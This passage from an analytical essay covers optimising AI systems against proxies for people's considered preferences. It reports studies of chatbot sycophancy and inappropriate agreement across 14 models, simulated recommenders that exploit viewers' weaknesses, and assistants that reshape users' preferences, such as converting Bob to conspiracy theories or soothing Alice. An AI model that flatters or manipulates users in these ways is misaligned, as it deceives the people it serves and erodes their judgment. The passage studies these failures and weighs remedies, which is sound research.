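| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters often preferred agreement where the user was right, which isn't flattery. This weakens the simple explanation that people teach chatbots to flatter them. But visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims. The two answers there usually come from different models, so some of that gap may exist because the more agreeable model also writes better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, so the effect of optimisation is unknown. The selection example gives a reason to worry about it, because a slight average advantage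 for flattery can become a large one among the answers with the highest predicted ratings.

The researchers did observe growth of this kind with automated judges. They had a language model write marking schemes for 20 admirable values, such as empathy and social harmony. The instructions didn't mention flattery, but the scheme for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". They then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on schemes that emphasised each value or its opposite. After 10 steps, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposites. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points (39.9 per cent against 36.9). The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to produce this result, and 20 values picked at random produced differences in both directions. The experiment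 therefore shows that optimisation can amplify flattery when a respectable standard implicitly rewards it, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

Giving models personal information about the user had a larger effect and required no training. When the researchers put a description of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even without the description, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages that sounded closed to disagreement and 14 per cent of those that sounded open to it. These users were invented, but if assistants treat real users similarly, they will least often correct the people whose present preferences are likely to differ most from their reflective ones.

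### Changing the person who judges

A system can exploit someone's weaknesses while leaving their preferences alone. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos a day. Each video has five features that bear on what the user enjoys, such as genre, and five that work as tricks, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches to the end is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and Δ_p is its distance from the user's weaknesses. The video is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to the user, and whatever else they might have done is worth 0, so matching their weaknesses makes them watch but does them no good.

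A system that knew everything about the user and tried to maximise completed views got 77 per cent of its videos watched and left the user about 2.4 points worse off each time. One that chose the video the user would value most got only 46 per cent watched, but left them about 3 points better off. The loss depends on what the researchers assumed about the user's other options. If those were worth 3 points less, both systems would leave the user better off, but the gap of 5.4 points between them would remain.

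Another system began with information only about the user's tastes. It served the user fairly well at first, then got worse as it learned their weaknesses from what they watched. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for a system to have information about people's irrationalities than about their values. This complicates value learning, because a model built to correct people's mistakes also identifies mistakes that can be exploited.

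Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the possibility that the person changes. They let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can alter θ as well as the outside world. In their example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later exposure scores 100. If doing nothing scores 0, then exposing him *H* times in a row scores

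−100 + 100 × (*H* − 1) = 100 × (*H* − 2)

The total is positive from the third exposure onwards, so a system that scores each moment by Bob's preferences at that moment will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents him from becoming a conspiracy theorist. But if he is already one at the start, it will keep him one. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned what a patient currently approves of might encourage unhealthy thought patterns that he would otherwise have come to question.

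Judging by final preferences has a different fault. Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. She ends up eating badly but content, and she endorses what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her at the start. The endorsement test in *Constructive Alignment* also relies on final preferences, so it has the same weakness if developers use it alone.

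Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often allows the system to do nothing at all. The mathematics does not determine which influence is undesirable. If the system had persuaded Bob to take up running, which he hated on the first day and loved from then on, the numbers could be identical, yet most people would approve of the influence.

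*Constructive Alignment* therefore adds further constraints. One limits how far and how fast a person's preferences may move from what they would have been under a baseline, such as a system that intervenes very little. Developers could estimate the difference by giving the baseline system to a random group of users. But this constraint does not account for the direction of the change. An advertisement that raises a smoker's craving from 6 to 9 and a clinic that lowers it from 6 to 3 move his preferences equally far. The paper concedes that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for problems such as addiction.

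Another constraint is that a system must not increase the factual errors on which people's preferences depend. This would rule out convincing Bob of false theories while still allowing the system to recommend running. It would not protect Alice if the assistant reassured her without telling her anything false. A better safeguard for her is to ask similar people who have never used the assistant to judge how it treated her. If they disapprove and she doesn't, researchers can show them her reasons. If they still disapprove, her endorsement probably results from the assistant's influence.

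### When parties know the model

Under modelled democracy, the party in government would be best placed to influence the simulation. Ilya Somin points out that the government would have to choose the test questions, their weights and the score that counts as fully informed, and could abuse its control over each. In *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, Gibbons examines this danger for tests that give knowledgeable citizens more power.

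Suppose 1,000 voters are alike in every recorded characteristic, and half of them support the government. On a fair test, equal numbers from each half pass, so the simulation puts support for the government at 50 per cent. The government then adds questions about its own achievements, and 300 of its supporters pass but only 200 of its opponents do. Because 60 per cent of those who pass support the government, the simulation now puts support across the whole group at 60 per cent, even though no one has learned anything or changed their mind.

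Gibbons thinks critics exaggerate how easy this would be. Courts might strike down a biased test, as American courts have struck down some electoral districts drawn along racial lines. The opposition could also find out which facts its supporters lack and teach them. He admits that neither defence is reliable. The US Supreme Court has declined to rule on districts drawn for party advantage, and teaching voters an answer is harder than writing a question they can already answer. He adds that governments can also abuse their power over speech, immigration and taxes, so a risk of capture cannot by itself be decisive.

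That is fair, but coaching creates a special problem for a simulation. In the example, the opposition could restore the 50 per cent result by getting another 100 of its supporters to pass. If both parties keep coaching, within the rules, until everybody passes, the simulation has no scores left to raise and its result is the ordinary vote. The voters will have memorised some answers without gaining the wide knowledge that those answers used to indicate, so the proxy will once again measure only their ordinary preferences.

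The simulation could also weaken protections that ordinary voting provides. Malcolm argues in *Epistocracy and Public Interests* that governments have to consider the interests of everyone who can vote because they may otherwise lose power. People keep the vote under modelled democracy, but as the earlier example of the voting weights showed, someone who does badly on the test may have no influence on the result, or may even push it the wrong way, so a party would gain little by courting them. Goldstein argues in *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem* that universal suffrage reassures the poor because elites cannot take back control over redistribution without openly revoking the vote. He is criticising Brennan's proposal for a council of competent citizens with a veto over legislation, but a simulation seems open to a similar objection, since a government could shift power by revising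 a questionnaire while everyone went on voting. Goldstein leaves open how large the problem would be in practice.

Social media users also adapt their posts to what the ranking rewards. Milli and colleagues point out that an engagement algorithm changes what people post and whom they follow, so over time it also changes the chronological feed used for comparison. Their results may therefore understate the algorithm's effect.

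Election officials could make coaching less effective by drawing the questions at random from a very large bank on the day of the survey. A party would then have to teach its supporters most of the bank, which would come closer to informing them. Whoever writes the bank could still bias it, but requiring all the main parties to approve each question would make that harder.

### Which remedies impose a standard?

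Fixing the standard in advance, including what would count as failure, prevents engineers from adjusting it until it agrees with present choices. But this also locks in the designer's opinions. If a health official decides beforehand that anyone who still smokes can't have reflected properly, a smoker who knows the risks has no way to show that she has. The standard should therefore specify conditions, such as a list of facts and a month to think, and leave the conclusion open, though someone must still choose the facts. *Constructive Alignment* admits that its constraints are normative choices, and it leaves others to set the permitted amounts of influence. Fixing such choices early makes them easier to inspect, but someone other than the user still makes them.

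Testing proxies on new samples of people who deliberate is a check on both the designer and the optimiser. When engineers test many proxies on the same people, the best score partly reflects luck. Suppose they test 20 proxies on 100 deliberators, and each proxy really predicts 60 per cent of people's considered choices. If the proxies' errors are unrelated, the best one will appear to predict about 69 per cent, but would predict only about 60 per cent in a new sample. New participants also haven't spent months using the system, so it has had less opportunity to shape what they endorse.

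The organisers can still impose their own preferences through the briefing. Having opposing experts check it reduces that risk, but doesn't help with considerations they all overlook. A sample also provides evidence about a group, and the woman who smokes may belong to a minority whose considered preferences differ from the majority's. In Dallas, most of the change in participants' policy opinions had faded ten months later, so developers would have to decide how long a considered opinion must last before it counts.

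Keeping measurement apart from optimisation means that the people who train a system never use the final measure as a target, and preferably never see it. An independent body might interview users every six months and publish only an overall result. This reveals inflated scores without requiring anyone to agree on what users ought to want, so it imposes less than a fixed standard does. But if the developer keeps releasing new versions until one gets a good result, the interviews become part of the optimisation and stop working as a check. The separation also doesn't correct for the assistant's influence on its users, because contented Alice will give the independent interviewer the same answer she gives the assistant. The interviewer therefore also needs to talk to people who have not used the assistant.

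Requiring consent is the strongest protection against imposed standards. The smoker hears that he would probably quit if he understood the evidence, and he decides whether the helper should act on that prediction. But his decision is itself an ordinary preference. If the helper needs his agreement every time, his ordinary preferences determine everything the helper does, and the proxy can affect only the advice he gets. If he agrees once and for all, he ends up like Alice, who bound her assistant in advance and later wanted a burger. A compromise is to let people commit in advance and withdraw after a delay, perhaps a day for fast food and longer for a pension. This compromise isn't available in an election, because one result binds everybody, including people who never agreed to the simulation.

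Consent therefore lets the person's present mistakes back in, but a fixed standard can exclude their sound objections along with the mistakes. Developers can reduce this conflict by using a designer's standard only where the person has no preference. Milli and colleagues tried this with their simulated feed. Among tweets that a user had rated equally, they ranked those without political hostility higher. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the user's own side, and it never placed a tweet above one that the user had rated higher.

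Another way is to use the fixed standard to make the prediction and the smoker's consent to decide what to do. The helper records that he would probably quit if he knew the facts, tells him so, and fetches the cigarettes if he still wants them. It does not revise the prediction just because he refuses to quit. But if he reads the evidence, thinks about it for the agreed month and goes on smoking, the prediction was wrong and the helper should change it.
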